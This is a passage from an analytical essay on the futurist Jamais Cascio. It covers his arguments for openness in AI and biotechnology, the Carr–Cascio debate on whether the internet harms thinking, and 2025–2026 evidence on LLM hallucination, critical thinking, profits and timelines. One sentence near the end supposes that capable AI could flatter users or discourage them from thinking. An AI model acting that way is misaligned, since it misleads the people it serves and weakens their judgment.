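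Cascio went on to argue that rivalry between states would defeat any treaty. Governments would fear a "singularity gap", in which an opponent gets the technology first, more than they feared the technology itself. This was a good forecast of how the United States and China would talk about AI twenty years later. It also poses a problem for his own proposal, because a government that won't give up a powerful technology for fear of its rivals is unlikely to publish it for them. Those who are behind do have a reason to publish, since it wins them users and outside help. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, now come from Chinese companies some months behind the American leaders, which do not release the weights of their strongest models.

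Cascio also argued that people who mean harm will get the knowledge anyway. He mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its history partly counts against his claim. The cult had money and trained scientists, yet it tried for years to make biological weapons and failed because its members lacked the practical skill to use published knowledge. Restricting access to that kind of skill can therefore stop some attackers, though not all.

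In his last two steps, Cascio argued that knowledge that enables an attack also enables the defence, and that many people looking for flaws will find them sooner than a few. His evidence was open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. He believed it was demonstrably harder to attack than closed-source software. Open code lets outsiders find flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks for them. In 2014 researchers discovered a serious flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, in the open-source program that protected much of the web's traffic. The flaw had been publicly visible for two years, in code maintained by a handful of overworked people.

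#### A biodefence network of home computers

Cascio used a US government programme to show how openness might work in practice. In early 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would upgrade its air-quality stations to detect some of the germs that terrorists might release. Cascio wrote that analysing the samples took enormous computing power, which limited the number of monitors and the range of germs they could detect. He proposed sending the data to millions of volunteers' home computers, in a project he called "CivilDefense@Home". Once the computers had spotted and confirmed a threat, any biologist with the time could download the data and start work on a treatment.

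The model was Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins fold. Cascio was right to trust volunteers. When Folding@home was used to study the coronavirus in 2020, so many people joined that it briefly had more computing power than the world's largest supercomputers combined. But he had misunderstood the cause of the delay. In BioWatch, the system the government built, workers collected filters by hand and took them to laboratories to be tested for genetic material, so a result could take a day and a half. Home computers would have saved very little of that time.

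#### First steps

Cascio admitted that a fully open society would take a long time to achieve, and suggested some first steps. He wanted governments to lift the restrictions on academic publishing that followed the attacks of September 2001, and public institutions to use open-source software, above all for electronic voting. He argued that publicly funded research should belong to the public, and that copyright should no longer reward companies for a century or more. In his view, the critical step was for the people developing powerful technologies to publish their research.

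Most of these proposals are useful whether or not a singularity happens, and governments have adopted parts of them. In 2022, for example, the White House told federal agencies to make the papers they fund free to read. Only the final proposal directly concerns dangerous technology, and it is the one Joy would have refused.

### Who decides what "friendly" means?

On 8 September 2007 Cascio took the argument to the people it concerned, the enthusiasts and researchers discussing advanced AI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. In the text that IEET published, he begins by asking whether the audience are being "good ancestors", and suggests that each of the four worlds of the Metaverse Roadmap could lead to a singularity. He then makes a new case for openness, concerned less with terrorists than with the values of programmers.

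Cascio told his audience that software is political because it reflects the choices and biases of the people who make it. Sometimes this is deliberate, as when a company writes an operating system to favour its own programs. More often, the makers build in what seems obviously right to them without noticing. He thought this would also be true of self-improving AI, since people would still choose which traits to encourage in the first generation and what counted as progress. Companies now train AI systems in much this way, by rewarding answers that their raters prefer or that fit their written principles.

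Cascio said that a machine that shares its makers' interests might be a good thing, and that people know better than to trust computers completely. The danger, he argued, is that they can't see what the machine's bias is. Developers who promise a machine with everyone's best interests at heart may mean something different by that phrase than everyone else does. He told the audience that talk of "friendly AI" would be meaningless if "the few hundred of us in this room" were the only people defining it.

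Cascio made two separate demands in this speech. At minimum, he wanted the public to take part in decisions about the singularity from early on, though he conceded that he did not know how to achieve this. His "preferred pathway" went further and called for developers to open their code so that millions of people could examine it, find its flaws and help write it. The technology writer and open-source advocate Glyn Moody highlighted the second demand in *Open Sourcing the Singularity* (2007) and praised Cascio's eloquence.

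The bioethicist James Hughes, who also spoke at the summit, wanted machine minds to need a licence before using abilities as dangerous as a car or a gun, and accountable democratic governments to control anything more dangerous. This plan would separate the two demands, giving the public a say through its governments without requiring anyone to publish the code.

Developers have since tried each half separately. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. In tests, the new model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and was about equally capable. The public helped write the rules, but the company kept the model and decided how to use it. Open-weight models, by contrast, can be downloaded by anyone,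 but a small staff has already chosen the training data and the behaviour to reward.

Publishing a model also reveals much less about its values than Cascio expected. A skilled person can read the instructions in a program, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a modern AI model. Outsiders who have the numbers can run experiments that a closed company might not allow, and researchers have learned a lot that way, though they still cannot find bias just by reading the file. Public participation and independent testing are the better remedy for the problem he raised in 2007, so his minimum demand has held up better than his preferred one.

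### Agency, delay and the long term

In *Singularity Scenarios*, Cascio (2009) wrote that machine intelligence was very likely possible but much harder than enthusiasts believed, partly because the only working example is the human brain and nobody knows how it produces a mind. He objected to how people discussed it. In *Jamais Cascio on the Singularity*, an interview with Danaylov (2012), the features that upset him most included the lack of human agency in the singularity story and the assumption that machines would be perfect.

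A defender of the idea might reply that this is a criticism of some believers and not of the forecast. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* argues that critics seize on the fixed dates, hype and complacency of some enthusiasts and then dismiss a prospect that remains real. This doesn't refute Cascio, who accepts the prospect. But his point about agency also needs qualifying, because people can influence how a technology develops without being able to stop it. His own argument about rivalry between states implies that people's power is limited.

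In January 2025 Cascio told Sirius that "the Singularity is not a sustainability strategy", because people already have the tools to limit climate change and lack only the will. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had taken the opposite view in 2024, saying that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

Cascio then attacked what he called one of the most visible movements to take a long-term view. He described it as a roundabout argument for doing nothing now, on the grounds that spending money on present problems slows down technologies that might someday help trillions of people. He added sarcastically that these technologies would enrich their promoters purely by coincidence. He did not name the movement, but he seems to have meant longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral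 priority today.

Longtermists would say that he has confused them with people who want to build AI as fast as possible. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying humanity's expansion into space by more than ten million years. By that reasoning, even a small increase in the risk of extinction would outweigh the benefit of building AI sooner. Toby Ord, another philosopher, ranked advanced AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Longtermist donors have also funded work on preventing pandemics, which protects people alive today as well as future generations.

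This answers the charge of haste well, but it answers the charge of neglecting the present less well. In an early version of a leading longtermist paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggested that someone comparing actions could often begin by ignoring their effects over the first hundred years. They later removed the passage. Cascio's question about being good ancestors shows that he shares the longtermists' concern for future people, but he disagrees with them about whether that concern could ever justify giving present problems a lower priority.

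### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Cascio's case for open code depends on the factual claim that sharing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. He treated this as a general truth, and in 2007 he cited digital security and the response to SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. SARS does show the value of openness about an outbreak, since the Chinese government's concealment deprived other countries of months of warning. But health workers stopped the disease by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, which didn't require anyone to publish a method for making the virus.

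Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that the effects of openness depend on what developers share. Publishing safety methods and goals looks beneficial. Publishing code and scientific results spreads the benefits of AI sooner and makes it harder for a small group to monopolise them, which was Cascio's great fear. But it also keeps rivals close behind the leader. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months testing a system that worries it and still be ahead, while a developer whose rivals have all its code loses its lead by pausing. Bostrom's analysis therefore suggests that openness could speed up the race for power that Cascio wanted it to restrain.

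For misuse, the most useful comparison is between a software flaw and a pathogen. When someone reports a flaw, the software's maker can often write a fix within days and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Disclosure therefore helps defenders a lot, provided that users install the fix. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2020 paper that people have drawn the wrong lessons from this experience about other fields, where a remedy may be slow, expensive or impossible.

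The coronavirus pandemic shows that open knowledge can speed up the design of a vaccine without protecting people quickly. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within two days. Cascio's principle worked as well as anyone could ask. But companies still had to test and manufacture the vaccines, so large-scale vaccinations began only in December, after more than 1.5 million people had died. If someone had released the virus deliberately, open knowledge would have produced a design just as quickly, but people would still have been exposed for eleven months. Joy had a similar worry, and he did more than call for secrecy. Huang reported in *How much do we need to know?* that Joy's venture-capital firm had set aside $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation.

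Open-weight models are free to copy, like software, but their makers cannot recall or repair copies already downloaded, and users can train away the safeguards. Defenders can use the models too, for instance to search their own systems for weaknesses without sending private code to another company.

Attackers can combine cheap open models with automated tools, as Joy might have predicted. Keeping a model's parameters private would not stop all of them, because some could misuse closed models instead, for example through stolen accounts. The relevant measure is how much more damage they can do with an open model than without one.

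Defenders who use AI to search for flaws are doing much what Cascio hoped his volunteers would do. But they then have to repair what they find, and a faulty update can itself do damage, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Repairing every system that has a flaw is often harder than finding the flaw, though Cascio assumes the opposite. A hospital with two computer technicians, for example, gains little from having a million more people look for flaws.

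For software, better records could settle much of this. Investigators would need to report which models attackers used and whether those attackers could have done the same damage without an open one. They would also need to measure how long attackers took to exploit new flaws after each major open release, and how long ordinary organisations took to fix them. If the repairs usually came first, Cascio would be right about software. Biology needs a different test, because waiting for attacks would be too dangerous. Researchers could compare how well novices perform harmless laboratory tasks with and without an open model's help, and governments could rehearse getting a new vaccine or treatment to the public quickly. Even if Cascio is right about software, the case for publishing the most dangerous biological knowledge remains weak as long as vaccines and treatments take months to reach the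 public.

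## Human thinking and present-day AI: how his view changed

In arguing for openness, Cascio assumes that people who can see the facts will use them well. He defended a version of that belief against the technology writer Nicholas Carr in The Atlantic in 2009, and gave up part of it in 2020. By 2026 he was arguing that current AI makes people worse at thinking, which is close to what Carr had said about Google.

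### The exchange in The Atlantic

*Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (Carr, 2008) began with Carr's own trouble reading books. His concentration drifted after two or three pages, friends reported the same thing, and he suspected that the hours he spent online were to blame. He argued that reading, unlike speech, does not come naturally, so every reader's brain has to build circuits for it, and readers of Chinese build different ones from readers of an alphabet. Adult brains also keep rewiring themselves with use. People who spend their days skimming should therefore get better at skimming and worse at following a long argument, and Carr thought they would also lose the habit of deep thought. He added that internet companies profit from distraction, because every click brings them more data and another chance to show an advertisement.

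Carr admitted that anecdotes prove little and that nobody had yet done the long-term experiments. His best evidence was a University College London study of two research websites, where visitors typically read a page or two of an article and moved on. The study doesn't show whether these people had ever read differently or could still finish a novel.

Cascio (2009) replied in the essay "Get Smarter", which opens with the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Some scientists think the eruption left only a few thousand human families alive. Cascio drew on the neurophysiologist William Calvin's idea that language and planning evolved in response to two million years of violent climate change. He argued that this century's dangers call for another such advance, and that this time people can produce it themselves with tools. In his view, writing and printing had already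 extended human memory, and the process was continuing with the internet, simulation software and drugs that improve concentration, which he had used himself.

He thought the overload Carr described was temporary, because the tools for managing information were still at an early stage. Meanwhile, the amount of material would exercise people's "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge. He also wrote that there was no going back in any case.

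The prehistory is the weakest part of this. Species that fail to adapt to a crisis leave nobody to write about it, so we can learn little about the odds of adapting from one species that survived. Toba also looks less deadly than it did in 2009, because archaeologists reported in 2018 that people at Pinnacle Point in South Africa had thrived through the eruption. The claim about fluid intelligence is better supported. IQ scores rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century, including on tests of abstract reasoning. But the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts had peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fallen. The fall began before Google existed, so Google can't have started it, but it counts against the idea that richer media keep making people smarter.

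*The Nöoscene* (Cascio, 2009), an abridged version of the essay, describes the tools he hoped for. He imagined a version of Twitter that learned which messages a user reads and which she discards. He expected such filters to grow into assistants that would handle routine dealings with other people by 2030. Social media companies soon built the filters, but tuned them to hold people's attention for advertisers, an incentive Carr had identified in 2008. Cascio told Sirius in 2025 that this tuning may be one cause of a more chaotic world. His forecast about assistants has held up better. By 2026, four years before his date, AI agents were carrying out long tasks for their users.

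The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan leaned towards Carr in his book *The Googlization of Everything*, but he accused both men of determinism. He thought Carr assumed that relying on the internet must weaken the brain, and Cascio assumed that pressure to get smarter must make people smarter. The charge fits Cascio better than Carr, who told readers to be sceptical of his scepticism and recalled that Socrates had feared writing without foreseeing its benefits. Cascio called strengthening fluid intelligence "the only viable approach", although he had complained in 2004 that singularity enthusiasts treat the future as something that simply happens.

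### What 895 people expected

The exchange led to a poll by the Pew Internet Project and Elon University, which ran from December 2009 to January 2010. Anderson and Rainie's *Does Google Make Us Stupid?* reports that 76 per cent of respondents, asked to choose between two descriptions of 2020, chose the one in which the internet had enhanced human intelligence and Carr was wrong. The respondents were 371 experts who regularly took part in these surveys and 524 others who had been recruited by experts or had some connection with the project. Silicon UK's *Using Google Doesn’t Make You Stupid Says Research* gives 81 per cent for the regular participants, which implies about 72 per cent for the others.

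The survey collected volunteers' guesses about conditions ten years away, including those of Google's chief economist, and did not measure anyone's thinking. The options were also poorly worded, because each combined a claim about intelligence with a verdict on Carr. Many respondents wrote in their comments that they expected the internet to strengthen some abilities and weaken others, but no option accurately described that view. Expert opinion is useful when the experts have studied the question, but in 2010 the research had barely started. To find out whether the internet weakens concentration, researchers have to change how people use it and then test their concentration.

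### Facebook changes his mind

Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) includes October 2020 interviews with Cascio and Carr. Carr thought the research had broadly supported him. He cited experiments by the psychologist Adrian Ward in which the mere presence of a phone reduced people's working memory. Ruiz Pardo and Minda failed to reproduce the effect in 2022.

Cascio said that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and other futurists had seen it as a technology of the mind and had taken "mind" to mean intelligence, when people also feel with their minds. He now distinguished media built around information, such as Wikipedia, from those built around interaction, such as Facebook. He argued that an evening lost in Wikipedia does little harm, but that social platforms constantly interrupt people with messages designed to provoke them.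 He said it would be "difficult to argue in favor of 'No'" if Carr were to ask whether Facebook was making people stupid.

This concession was real but limited. Cascio still didn't accept that searching for information damages thought, and he still hoped that "human-machine hybrid minds" would help people deal with complicated problems. An experiment that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published that year supports his emphasis on emotion. They paid a random group of Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left became a little happier and less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news.

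### "Spicy auto-correct"

In January 2025 Cascio told Sirius that he calls large language models (LLMs) "spicy auto-correct". LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn to predict what comes next from enormous amounts of text. His example was a chatbot answer stating that water freezes at 32°F and is therefore still liquid at 27°F. He thought the model had learned the pattern that a number below a target usually hasn't reached it, but had not learned what freezing is.

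Cascio connected this with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols and pass other symbols back. His answers could come from a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program, because a program, like the man, manipulates symbols by their shape.

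Cascio thought the Chinese room was not intelligent but could be part of a larger system that is. This departs from Searle. When critics replied in 1980 that the whole system of man, rules and room understands Chinese, Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. He gave a similar answer to people who proposed simulating a brain neuron by neuron. Cascio finds a brain emulation the easiest kind of machine mind to imagine as sapient, but if Searle is right about LLMs, his argument counts against brain emulations too.

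The thought experiment also explains the mistake about ice poorly. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are excellent because he wanted to show that perfect answers would not prove understanding. The thought experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that a machine without understanding will make mistakes or be unable to solve some problems.

In the interview, Cascio complained mainly about how companies use AI. He said they were building it "into everything with a chip", often where it did the job badly and users could not refuse it. He disliked Google's AI summaries above search results, and he thought managers who replaced writers and programmers with AI were getting worse work. He also objected to biased and unethically gathered training data, AI's energy use, and the training of models on other models' output. His first remedy was to stop adding AI to every digital product.

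He didn't think this would last. He expected developers to compensate for bias and to solve, or at least control, the problem of models producing made-up facts. He also believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, was possible and would be transformative.

### AI and resilience

A year later, Cascio (2026) was gloomier when he described what people need to be resilient, in a piece for an Elon University study of how people might cope with AI. They need to know what they want and be able to act on it, and to understand how the things they depend on work and might fail. They also need to think critically, notice trouble, and have backups and enough money and emotional strength to keep going when a system breaks. Ideally, they can also share ideas freely.

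He argued that machine minds could support every one of these conditions but that current AI can weaken them all, in some cases seemingly by design. The essay doesn't explain how this happens for each condition, though for some it is easy to see. A company that lets its translators go because a model does the work has no backup if the model fails. Someone who asks a chatbot to settle every choice gets little practice in working out what she thinks and wants. The harm to free communication is much less obvious, because the same translation model lets people talk to each other who previously could not.

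Many of his peers share the worry about control. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reported that 56 per cent of 540 experts did not expect machines in 2035 to let people easily control most decisions made with technology. Like the canvass in which most respondents disagreed with Carr, this one was not scientific.

Cascio expected "a world of getting by", in which AI is just good enough for most people to put up with it, as they put up with online advertising, while sceptics who know how to block it do so. He thought the biggest companies would survive even if investment collapsed. He considered a public backlash possible, but after thirty years of foresight work he had learned not to count on people changing, so he put more hope in somebody inventing a better kind of AI. There is now evidence, most of it from 2025, relevant to four of his claims.

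#### Can anyone trust the output?

Cascio wrote that confabulation, the invention of plausible falsehoods, is "intrinsic" to the structure of language models, so people can never fully trust their output. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, analysed the problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. A model that has seen such a fact at most once can't infer it from other facts, so if it has to answer, it will often be wrong.

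The usual tests then reward it for answering anyway. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. The paper proposes taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake, where *t* is the confidence the examiner wants. Guessing then pays only if

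*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which means *p* > *t*.

If the examiner wants 90 per cent confidence, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only when it is at least that sure. Declining to answer can prevent many mistakes. In OpenAI's own figures for one test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model declined 1 per cent and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, with almost as many correct answers. So confabulation is intrinsic only to a model that must always answer.

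Another remedy is to check the output. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with a search for proofs, solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its solutions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to trust the language model. Cascio's idea that an LLM might be one component of a larger intelligent system describes AlphaProof rather well, but "spicy auto-correct" does not.

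The same month, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and for Claude the rate was one in three. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Voters have no equivalent of Lean for checking such answers. They can check with their election office, but that makes the chatbot largely unnecessary. Cascio's point holds for this everyday kind of use, but he is wrong to extend it to everything the models produce.

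#### Does it weaken critical thinking?

Cascio described a "measurable decline in critical thinking skills" caused by LLMs. Several studies from 2025 suggest this but don't establish it. In one, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 professionals, who described 936 times they had used AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported putting less critical thought into the task. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort, and someone can make less effort without losing the skill.

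A study led by Nataliya Kosmyna at the MIT Media Lab measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small, though, and people remember little of a text they did not really write.

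Experiments that test people after taking the AI away are more informative. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints, or without AI. Compared with the group without AI, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone sat unaided. The hints largely prevented this harm. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported similar results for 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the rest. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

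Both experiments support Cascio's concern about people who hand over a task they are trying to learn. Testing the larger claim of a general decline in critical thinking would require following the same people for years.

#### Is anyone making money?

Cascio's phrase "persistent lack of actual profit" fairly describes OpenAI's early years of rapid growth. CNBC reported in September 2024 that the company expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. The description does not fit the whole industry, since Nvidia, which sells the chips, has made enormous profits from the same boom.

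Losses this large are much more relevant to whether investors will get their money back than to whether the technology works. Amazon lost money in every full year until 2003. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also been falling fast, which would help OpenAI if customers kept paying the same prices. But if competitors pass the savings on, customers will benefit and OpenAI may not.

#### How far away is better AI?

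Cascio placed the AI he would welcome beyond "the next couple of decades". His examples were brain emulation, machine learning that doesn't generate text or images, and narrow tools such as regression analysis. But these have different timetables. Regression is more than two hundred years old, and AlphaFold 2, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was already transforming biology in 2021. Brain emulation may well take decades, since in 2024 scientists had only just published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. That brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human's.

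If "good AI" means AI that does valuable work, his estimate looks far too long, and the systems he dismissed are the ones doing that work. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measured software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of task the leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks they could complete more reliably, four times in five, were much shorter, but the trend is still hard to reconcile with a wait of twenty years.

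Cascio could reply that his objection was never mainly about ability. A very capable system can still flatter its users or discourage them from thinking, and better performance may make this worse because people have less reason to check its answers. That part of his case holds even if LLMs keep improving, but it supports changing how companies design and sell LLMs, not waiting for a different technology.

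### Extinction, alignment and law

Cascio does not appear to have published a sustained argument about human extinction from AI, particular AI laws, or alignment (the technical problem of making AI pursue what people intend). In the 2026 essay, he mentions that AI might kill people only while mocking the industry's self-promotion, and he counts regulators among those with "very little power". Otherwise, he has relied on public participation and openness as safeguards.

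Cascio made his clearest statement on AI catastrophe in "Get Smarter". In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Smart Cascio article in Atlantic*, he doubted that an AI would explosively improve itself and expected an artificial mind to be "more a tool of narrow utility than something especially apocalyptic". The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov disputed this at length. The Foresight Institute's blogger defended Cascio's view, arguing that AI would arrive piece by piece and that people would use each piece to make themselves smarter.

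"Narrow utility" no longer describes AI well, now that one model can write software, discuss medicine and prove theorems. The rest of Cascio's reassurance was his 2009 argument that the advances that might produce a machine mind would also strengthen human intelligence, so people could always stay a step ahead. If LLMs weaken their users' thinking, as he now believes, people lose that protection as the machines improve, and he has not yet said what should replace it.
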